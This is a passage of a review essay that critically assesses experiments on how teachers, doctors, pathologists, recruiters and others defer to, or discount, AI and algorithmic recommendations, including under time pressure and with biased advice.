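The results by type of teacher suggest that confidence with technology does not protect against deference. When marks were harsh, the AI label had a significant effect on teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44) and those under 51 (0.46). It had no significant effect on teachers with low technological literacy. The effect was 0.53 among humanities teachers but was not significant among science and mathematics teachers, who may well be the most data-literate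 group in the sample. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap. They also did not measure data literacy, which is different from confidence with technology.

They explain the effect by arguing that a harsh AI mark looks competent, but this explanation has weaker support than the effect itself. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be separate shares of the effect. The teachers also rated ability and responsibility after grading the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the teachers deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

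### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave's January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include an unaided group. Participants worked on seven puzzles of a type that people often answer quickly and wrongly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

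In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but its ability hardly matters because the instructions fixed its answers.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they hardly told the two apart. They were more confident in their answers than those working alone (77% against 65%), though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

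Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. The experiment shows that the chatbot's wrong answers did harm, but not how much scrutiny people applied, because someone who reads the explanation carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it. The experiment also had no group that received human advice, so advice from a confident friend might have had the same effect.

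Relying on the chatbot also improved accuracy overall. The two figures average to about 51% correct with access to it, compared with 46% without. If people had behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is low partly because people working alone did so badly. A benefits officer who is right on 80% of files would need much more accurate software to benefit from relying on it this heavily.

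People who overrode the chatbot did not always answer correctly. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer the other 7.1% of the time. Counting every override as a correction would therefore put the correction rate at about 27% instead of 20%.

Motivation and feedback improved matters. In the third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers it received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and it followed slightly more of the correct ones. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback did this. A benefits officer would rarely get such prompt feedback. (The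 other experiment in the series tested time pressure, which the next section covers.)

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

Reliance may also grow with use. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) reports two experiments in which people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot's help. People who received direct answers relied on it more than those who received instructions. In the second experiment, the chatbot later gave wrong guidance on new problems, and people who had been relying on its direct answers did worse. Errors can therefore be harder to catch when software has usually been right, for example on nine files out of ten.

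### Doctors who could have learned from their patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether physicians who see the results of their decisions notice that an AI system is wrong. Each physician, recruited online, saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

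The labels did not predict how patients would respond to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

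At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the rest, so a physician who compared the two groups would think that the AI was right. Comparing only the treated patients would reveal the error, because 70% of them would recover in each group. Knowing which patients to compare is a data literacy skill that medical training does not guarantee, although Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with clinical research experience might do better.

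In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Neither experiment included an unaided group or a group that believed a person had assigned the labels, so they cannot show that the AI mattered. Any official-looking label might have had the same effect, since the same team had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users who saw patient classifications not attributed to an AI. The physicians also had no medical history to check the labels against, and many may have assumed that somebody had already validated the system. It was reasonable for them to trust it for the first few patients, but not to still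 believe it after 60.

### Monitors who left the worst errors alone

In the previous two studies, people intervened too little. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people intervened often and still made the predictions less accurate. In autumn 2021, the researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American pupils' percentile ranks in a national mathematics test. Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two recommendations for each pupil were almost identical.

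Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Those who could adjust it did so 63% of the time, but their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who could not.

Participants were also worst at correcting large errors, which is what organisations most want a reviewer to do. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they adjusted a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if it was a large error and by 11.3 if it was not. This happened whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person.

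The likely reason is that Sele and Chugunova's participants had no way to tell which recommendations were bad. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used, such as family background and favourite subject, and a pupil who does far better than those facts suggest looks like any other. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants could check an answer by working through the puzzle, and they at least overrode wrong answers more often than right ones. An officer who sees only the software's summary of a file is in the same position as Sele and Chugunova's participants.

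Sele and Chugunova report some evidence of automation bias. Participants were equally likely to adjust human and model recommendations, but when they did, they moved the human ones about 0.9 percentiles further, a very small effect on a scale of 100.

### Evidence that people trust algorithms too little

The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. People who had not seen its mistakes were indifferent or preferred it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's advice over a person's. Sele and Chugunova's results fit this second pattern. Their participants never learned how accurate the predictions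 were, and they chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its recommendation and 73% when they could.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, found the opposite of deference in a survey experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners at the end of 2025. The doctors read descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of an infection, then estimated it again after receiving a test result. For half of the doctors, the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test strip, and for the other half it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records.

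Huang and colleagues told both groups that the test detects 80% of infections and clears 60% of patients who have none. Both groups should therefore have changed their estimates by the same amount. The doctors with the dipstick changed theirs by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors with the AI tool by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34% of doctors barely reacted to the test result for most patients, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

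Because the accuracy is known, one can calculate how much each result should have changed the doctors' estimates. The odds of an infection double after a positive result (0.8/0.4) and fall to a third after a negative one (0.2/0.6). A doctor who starts with a 50% estimate should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result is more informative. The doctors took this into account with the dipstick. With the AI tool, they reacted about correctly to positive results but too little to negative ones, and prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

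The same doctors could also give the tool's information too much weight. In a later part of the survey, they saw an AI result together with a dipstick result. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick, which made the second result largely redundant. They still changed their estimates almost as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent, so they were counting the same evidence twice. This is an error in handling data, and general trust or distrust of AI does not explain it. An officer makes the same mistake if she treats a fraud score and an alert based on that score as two reasons for suspicion.

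The experiment compared AI with a test that doctors have used for years, so the result may reflect caution about new tools as much as caution about AI. It does not show whether these doctors would have preferred a colleague's opinion.

### Selective adherence

A third possibility is that people accept whatever advice suits them, rather than consistently deferring to algorithms or avoiding them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 people saw the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from another source. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

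The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also tested selective adherence. Participants followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, and this was equally true of the algorithm's advice and the expert's. If reviewers behave like this, the software lets them act on prejudices they already have, and replacing it with an expert adviser would not prevent this.

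The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's use of a risk algorithm had contributed to discrimination against families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it, and civil servants may behave differently from the public. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from one sample of citizens. A later section covers a European experiment on hiring and lending that is also relevant to selective adherence.

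Goulas and colleagues later found that an AI label changed professionals' decisions, but only when the error was harsh. Averaging over harsh and lenient errors could have hidden this effect, so the null results from the Netherlands do not rule out a similar effect for particular kinds of advice.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the experiments made different comparisons.

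| Experiment | Comparison with working alone | Comparison with another source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | No | Human colleague | More deference to AI when its mark was too harsh |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | No | Wrong AI answers reduced accuracy |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No | Doctors kept believing wrong labels |
| Sele and Chugunova | No | Another participant | Slightly smaller corrections to the algorithm |
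| Huang and colleagues | Each doctor's own first estimate | Dipstick test | Less weight on AI |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No | Human expert | No difference between sources |

When researchers compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person, the differences were small, absent or limited to one kind of error. The large effects came from receiving wrong advice at all, or from comparing an unfamiliar tool with a familiar one. There is therefore only weak evidence that people defer to machines *because they are machines*. The evidence that wrong advice pulls people towards wrong answers is strong, and this matters more for an organisation that plans to rely on reviewers.

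Deference also depends on the task. The Danish doctors began with symptoms they knew how to interpret and formed their own estimate before they saw the AI result. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues faced an invented disease and an unknown drug, with only the label to start from. People with their own opinion can compare the advice with it. Cognitive forcing, the practice of making people think before they accept advice, is based on the same reasoning.

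Experience may help for the same reason. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that medical students deferred more to wrong AI advice than experienced primary care physicians did on the same diagnostic task. The researchers think experts check an AI's explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. This would also fit Vinas and colleagues' result, since their participants could not have had experience with an invented disease.

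### What these experiments cannot show about daily work

Most of these studies used vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Huang and colleagues defend the method well, arguing that only an invented case lets researchers change a test's source while keeping its accuracy the same. They also point out that doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey came from clinics that prescribe more to real patients.

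But the participants encountered far more errors than most reviewers do. The suggested mark was wrong for every teacher, the patient labels were worthless throughout, and the chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles. When software errs on one file in ten, a reviewer has less reason to expect an error in any one file, and after a week of correct recommendations she may stop checking for them. A teacher grading one exercise for a survey also has no queue of work, no manager who dislikes overrides and no student who will appeal.

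Figures from working systems suggest that the difference could be large. Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and staff confirm or change its assessment. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Such a high agreement rate limits how many errors staff can catch. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff change 3.2% of its assessments, they can catch at most 32% of its errors, even if every change is correct. The agreement rate does not prove automation bias, however, because staff may accept a doubtful high-risk rating out of caution.

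## Experiments that put reviewers under time pressure

A reviewer in a hurry might defer more to the software for two reasons. The first is that she gathers less evidence. An officer who opens two of a claimant's five documents is less likely to find the payslip that contradicts the software. The second is anchoring, in which people often start from the first figure they see and adjust it as they think. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, suggest that an AI recommendation works as an anchor and that people short of time stop adjusting too soon. If the software puts a claimant's monthly income at £1,900 and the documents support £1,400, a hurried officer might adjust the figure to £1,700 and stop there.

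If haste works by making an officer gather less evidence, it should hurt her decisions even when she has no software. If it works through anchoring, its effect should depend on the order of events. Haste should keep her close to the software's recommendation if she sees that first, but close to her own figure if she has already written one down.

More deference under pressure is not always automation bias, because haste makes her judgement worse and leaves the software as accurate as before.

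### Deadlines, quotas, interruptions and fatigue

"Time pressure" covers several conditions that an office would experience differently. A deadline per case limits the minutes for each file. A quota per shift sets the total number of files and lets the officer divide her time among them. Interruptions take up her time and make her lose her place in the file. Fatigue reduces how much she can do in a given time.

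Most experiments set a deadline for each case, because a countdown is easy to put on a screen. But a per-case deadline is a poor substitute for a quota. In the time-budget model from earlier, a full check takes 12 minutes, so an officer with a strict limit of 7 minutes per file could never complete one. If she instead has 420 minutes for 60 files, she can fully check half of them.

A few studies come closer to the other conditions. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people plan simulated missile strikes and tightened the time requirements towards the end of the mission, a bit like a shift that is running late. Participants used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Fatigue is studied separately, for example in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*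 (2011).

The deadlines in these experiments range from seconds to hours. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave people 4 or 15 seconds per scenario, while *Offloading Score* (2026) gave them one or four hours to build a web application with AI tools. *Offloading Score* treats it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance, which should be higher in the one-hour group if it works. The experiments behind that assumption are less consistent than this suggests.

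### Sick aliens and a countdown

Swaroop and colleagues recruited laypeople online in the United States and asked them to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could work out every answer from the screen. Two medicines could treat each alien, and one was better.

An AI recommended the better medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations on which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. This measure covers more than accepting wrong recommendations, because an inferior medicine still treated the alien.

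One group of participants had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. A third answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. A fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements.

Participants under pressure saw two timers, one for the shift and one that counted down a suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second timer ran out, it turned red and began counting into negative numbers.

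In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. The results were mixed. When the recommendation came first, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). One likely reason the difference was not clearer is that people who began without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after they were gone, so their second shift without timers was still rushed. It is unknown whether such habits last beyond a 20-minute session. If they do, an office that rushes its staff through a backlog may still get rushed reviews after the backlog has cleared.

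The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers.

| Arrangement | Overreliance: no timers → timers | Accuracy: no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle: no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Recommendation first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
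| Mixture | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

When the recommendation came first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29 points, so the effect is probably real but might be modest.

It is less certain that time pressure does more damage when the recommendation comes first than when people answer first. Overreliance rose by 18 points when the recommendation came first and by 8 when people answered first, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Swaroop and colleagues found a significant difference between the two arrangements among people with timers and no significant difference among people without them, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the timers' effect differed. A later section discusses answering first as a remedy.

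Accuracy hardly changed, even though overreliance rose so much. Only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so an 18-point rise in following flawed ones affected about 7% of all puzzles, and participants still got partial credit on half of those. Following the AI also helped on the other 60%. The timers lowered accuracy by 15 points for participants with no AI, but by only 3 points for those who saw a recommendation first. The AI alone would have scored 70%, so participants had more reason to defer to it as their unaided accuracy fell.

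Reviewers were accepting many more of the software's mistakes, but a council that tracked only total accuracy would see little to worry about. The increase matters a good deal if those mistakes mostly affect one group of claimants.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment added time pressure to their puzzles, which people worked on with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, and wrong answers lowered accuracy whether or not people were in a hurry.

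People who overrelied more on the AI in the first ten minutes of the second experiment also tended to overrely more in the last ten, with or without timers. Swaroop and colleagues could not significantly predict overreliance from personality questionnaires, though the questionnaires were very short. Even under time pressure, the half of participants who overrelied least were more accurate than both the AI alone and the people without AI. This comparison is somewhat circular, but the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second.

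### Pressure before and after the first answer

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They separately varied how long people had to look at the problem and how long they had to make the final decision. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of having less time for the first look depended on the task.

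So haste at the last stage made people defer less to the AI. Anchoring predicts this if the anchor is their own first answer, because they would need time to be persuaded away from it. By contrast, according to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people with more time moved further from the AI's recommendation and closer to what they knew themselves.

On this reading, people in a hurry tend to favour whichever answer came first. The fit is imperfect, because overreliance in the alien experiment also rose slightly among people who answered first. That rise was small enough to be noise, and Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the two stages separately. Still, an office that wants to predict the effect of a deadline should consider what reviewers see on the screen when their time starts.

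### Pathologists with ten seconds

Much of the recent evidence from professionals comes from one experiment, which the computer scientist Emely Rosbach and her co-authors have written up several times. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024; published in April 2025) describes 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to decide whether a sample is fit for certain genetic tests, and pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long.

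Each participant first worked alone, then at least two weeks later saw the same images with estimates from a real AI. The AI was accurate on about half the images and badly off on many of the others. For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the countdown ended.

The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the AI as

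weight = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the estimate from the first round. Suppose a pathologist first said 20% and the AI says 40%. If her final answer is 20%, the weight is 0; if it is 40%, the weight is 1; if it is 30%, the weight is 0.5.

The average weight was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. For the pathologist in the example, that difference raises the final answer slightly, from 29.8% to 31%.

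The measure ignores direction. A final answer of 25%, which moves towards the AI's figure, gives a weight of 0.25, and so does a final answer of 10%, which moves away from it. The two estimates were also weeks apart, so a pathologist who ignored the AI completely but changed her mind about the image would score above zero. However, a regression that estimated separate weights for the AI's figure and the pathologist's own figure gave a similar result. Under pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the pathologist's fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

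The reported p-value of 0.005 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Earlier studies had found effects in both directions, so a two-tailed test is more appropriate, and it doubles the p-value to about 0.01. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a later two-tailed analysis, with slightly different averages, that found a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The result is still statistically significant, but with 28 people its size is uncertain, and the figures are compatible with a rise of about 0.01 to 0.11.

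Although pathologists gave the AI more weight under time pressure, they did not reverse more correct answers. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted how often a pathologist working alone was on the correct side of the 25% threshold that one genetic test requires, and wrong AI advice then moved her across it. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each time. The denominator includes assessments where the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong recommendations that pathologists accepted.

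In those 19 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19 without it. The researchers conclude that pressure made automation bias more severe. That may be true, but with only 19 cases in each condition and such varied individual errors (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points), the difference could be due to chance.

The AI made the pathologists more accurate overall. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, respectively. As in the alien experiment, relying on the advice was a reasonable response to having less time.

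Rosbach and colleagues also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, which here means a readiness to accept wrong advice that agrees with one's own wrong estimate. They report that pressure weakened it. Their evidence is a regression slope that relates the distance of a pathologist's first estimate from the AI's figure to the distance of her final estimate from it. Under pressure, the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56. But if a pathologist gives the AI's figure a fixed weight *w*, the slope is 1 − *w*, so it falls whenever she gives the AI more weight. The drop may therefore reflect the same finding as before, and it doesn't show whether time pressure makes people more selective about which advice they accept.

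Experience seemed to matter more than time pressure. Participants reported their experience in four bands, and each higher band was associated with about 0.06 less weight on the AI's advice, the same size as the countdown's effect. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience, and experience can't be randomly assigned. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, while those who had been more confident working alone relied on it slightly less.

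Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists in a laboratory are pressed by the number of specimens waiting, not by a countdown on each one. The participants also did not have the patients' clinical background and knew that no patient depended on their answers.

### What hurried people do not look at

Most of this evidence concerns wrong advice that people could see. Errors of omission need a different kind of experiment.

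Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image a piece at a time with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had inspected. Some participants had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. For half of the bags, an automated aid indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms.

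Overall accuracy was 90% when people had ten seconds and 84% when they had five. When a bag contained no threat, people with less time uncovered less of it before calling it safe, with or without the aid. This directly supports the first explanation, that people gather less evidence when they are rushed. The aid also led people to stop searching threat-free bags earlier.

Time pressure did not make these participants depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that their deadlines were milder than those in earlier studies that found greater dependence, and that the aid did not improve accuracy. Participants judged 88% of bags correctly without it and 86% with it.

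Time pressure also made participants rely more on their expectations. In 70% of the bags with a weapon, the weapon was in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with five seconds they did about 5 percentage points worse when the weapon was outside that quarter. Choosing where to look is probably the best use of data literacy when time is short, as the time-budget model implied, but it makes errors elsewhere easier to miss. For example, an officer who has learned that errors cluster in self-employed claims will find more of them there but may miss a pensioner whose claim was wrongly refused.

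In the experiment, a bag counted as safe if the participant ran out of time, so some of the threats counted as missed by hurried participants may have been in bags they never judged. Offices have similar rules. If the software's recommendation takes effect when nobody has reviewed a file by the deadline, it can stand without anyone having agreed with it.

In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (published online in 2022), people searched for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was present when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under time pressure, and also less with the aid, apparently because they followed it without much checking. With or without time pressure, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, because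 their interventions did more harm than good.

### Data literacy, haste and biased advice together

None of these experiments varies data literacy, time pressure and biased advice together. The planted errors in the alien puzzles were random, so they did not disadvantage any group. The pathologists' AI made real mistakes, but they were about tissue rather than people. Rastogi and colleagues came closest to testing knowledge and time at once. As Rosbach and colleagues describe it, people in that experiment predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and those with relevant knowledge of the task were better at moving away from the AI's prediction. But that knowledge was about students, not about data literacy skills such as reading an error rate.

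Time pressure may increase the influence of prejudice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research, without AI, in which time pressure amplified implicit racial bias. Ask and Granhag (2007), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed. If reviewers do the same, time pressure would increase selective adherence.

The effect of data literacy in such conditions is hard to predict. Its benefit might vanish, as it does in the time-budget model when reviewers only have time to glance. Or it might grow, because a data-literate reviewer can discount a weak fraud flag at once while others have to investigate it.

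An experiment could settle this, but it would have to be large. Suppose trained and untrained people review files with and without a deadline, and overreliance varies between people about as much as it did in the second alien experiment, where the standard deviation was roughly 27 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that haste shrinks the benefit of training by 10 points, the researchers would need about

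7.85 × 4 × 0.27² / 0.10² ≈ 230

people in each of the four groups, or more than 900 altogether. Adding biased advice need not require more groups, since every participant could review claimants from two populations, with more wrongful refusals planted in one. The researchers would then also have to measure whether the gap between the two populations widened, which could take more people still. For the answer to apply to an office, they should replace the countdown with a quota and let participants decide which files get their time.

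## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased recommendations

Several experiments have tested how reviewers respond to biased advice, without varying training or time pressure. Reviewers can correct the bias, pass it on or add their own.

### Recruiters and bankers

The experiment closest to the benefits officer's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, from the summer of 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI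 that took gender and nationality into account.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks earlier that year. They spent five minutes adding up rows of four numbers, and they decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points and the money tripled. Recruiters earned more when the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid. The researchers knew how each applicant had performed and trained the AI systems on those results.

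The fair AI used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a short questionnaire. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, which raised accuracy from about 85% to about 92% in lending and 91% in hiring. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers first tried to correct the fair AI statistically for both traits, but could not get satisfactory results, so they left the traits out. Leaving them out does not guarantee equal approval rates or equal error rates across genders and nationalities.

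Participants were in a good position to notice the bias. Of these, 45% worked with data and statistics very often and another 47% sometimes, according to the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had screened out about a third of the people who started, for failing questions that tested whether they understood the task. Before choosing, participants saw how much weight the AI gave to each trait. The screen then showed a grade for each trait and an overall grade, so the bonus for being a man appeared next to the word "Male". The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

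Participants gave the two systems equal weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and no more often when the AI was fair. They also rated the two systems as equally fair.

The warning resembles the notice that Laux and Ruschemeier fear providers will treat as enough to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. People who received it did not follow the generic AI less than others followed the fair one. But everyone who used the generic AI received a warning, so the warning may have had an effect that the experiment could not detect.

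Without AI, participants overall favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, but the bankers among them favoured neither gender, and Italian participants favoured neither nationality. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants still preferred German applicants. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and towards Germans. According to the 2024 paper, this produced discrimination against women. In the more cautious 2025 report, only male participants clearly switched from favouring women to favouring men.

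### Advice that people mostly ignored

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The reason is in the earnings.

| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid, participants' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
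| Hiring: correct sums, participants' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants who decided alone chose applicants no better than chance, and access to an AI did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following either AI, but they trusted it too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

"Aversion" may still be too strong a word. Recruiters earned 4 points per correct sum, and 100 points were worth €4.30, so ignoring the AI cost them between 22 and 84 cents on average. No recruiters received the same advice from a human expert, so they may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, not just an AI. The benefit of following the AI may also be overstated, because the models had been trained on the results of the same applicants who appeared in the pairs.

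It seems odd that advice people followed only 55% of the time could change who got hired. An example with partly invented numbers shows how. Suppose reviewers without AI choose the man in half of all pairs that contain a man and a woman. An AI then recommends the man in 80% of these pairs, and reviewers follow 55% of its recommendations, whoever they favour. The share of pairs in which the man wins is

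0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53

or 53%. In 10,000 such pairs, 300 women lose a job they would otherwise have got.

The reviewers in this example reject nearly half of the AI's recommendations, but they reject recommendations for women as readily as those for men. General scepticism weakens the AI's influence without changing its direction. To restore an even split, the reviewers would have to follow about 51% of the recommendations for men and 55% of those for women. They would need to know which sex the AI favours, and even then they would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling 53% from 50% takes about 4,400 decisions with the AI and another 4,400 without it.

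### Did people follow the advice they liked?

Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Selective adherence could explain this pattern, but so could a simpler process in which participants give all the AI's advice equal weight. If a recruiter prefers men and every recommendation sways her by the same small amount, she will still agree with the AI more often when it recommends a man.

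The experiment's evidence that people gave *more* weight to advice they were inclined to agree with is mixed. The generic AI influenced male participants more than female ones, which fits selective adherence. The 2025 report's account of nationality is inconsistent, with the shift towards Germans described as larger among Italian participants in one passage and among German participants in another.

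The researchers also tested a worry that the economist T. A. Khan raised in 2023, that an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter hires a man over a woman unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, a recruiter with an accurate AI sees the 1-point difference and hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter might misjudge the woman as an 8 and the man as a 5, and hire the woman. Accurate information prevents such errors, which sometimes help the people the recruiter is prejudiced against.

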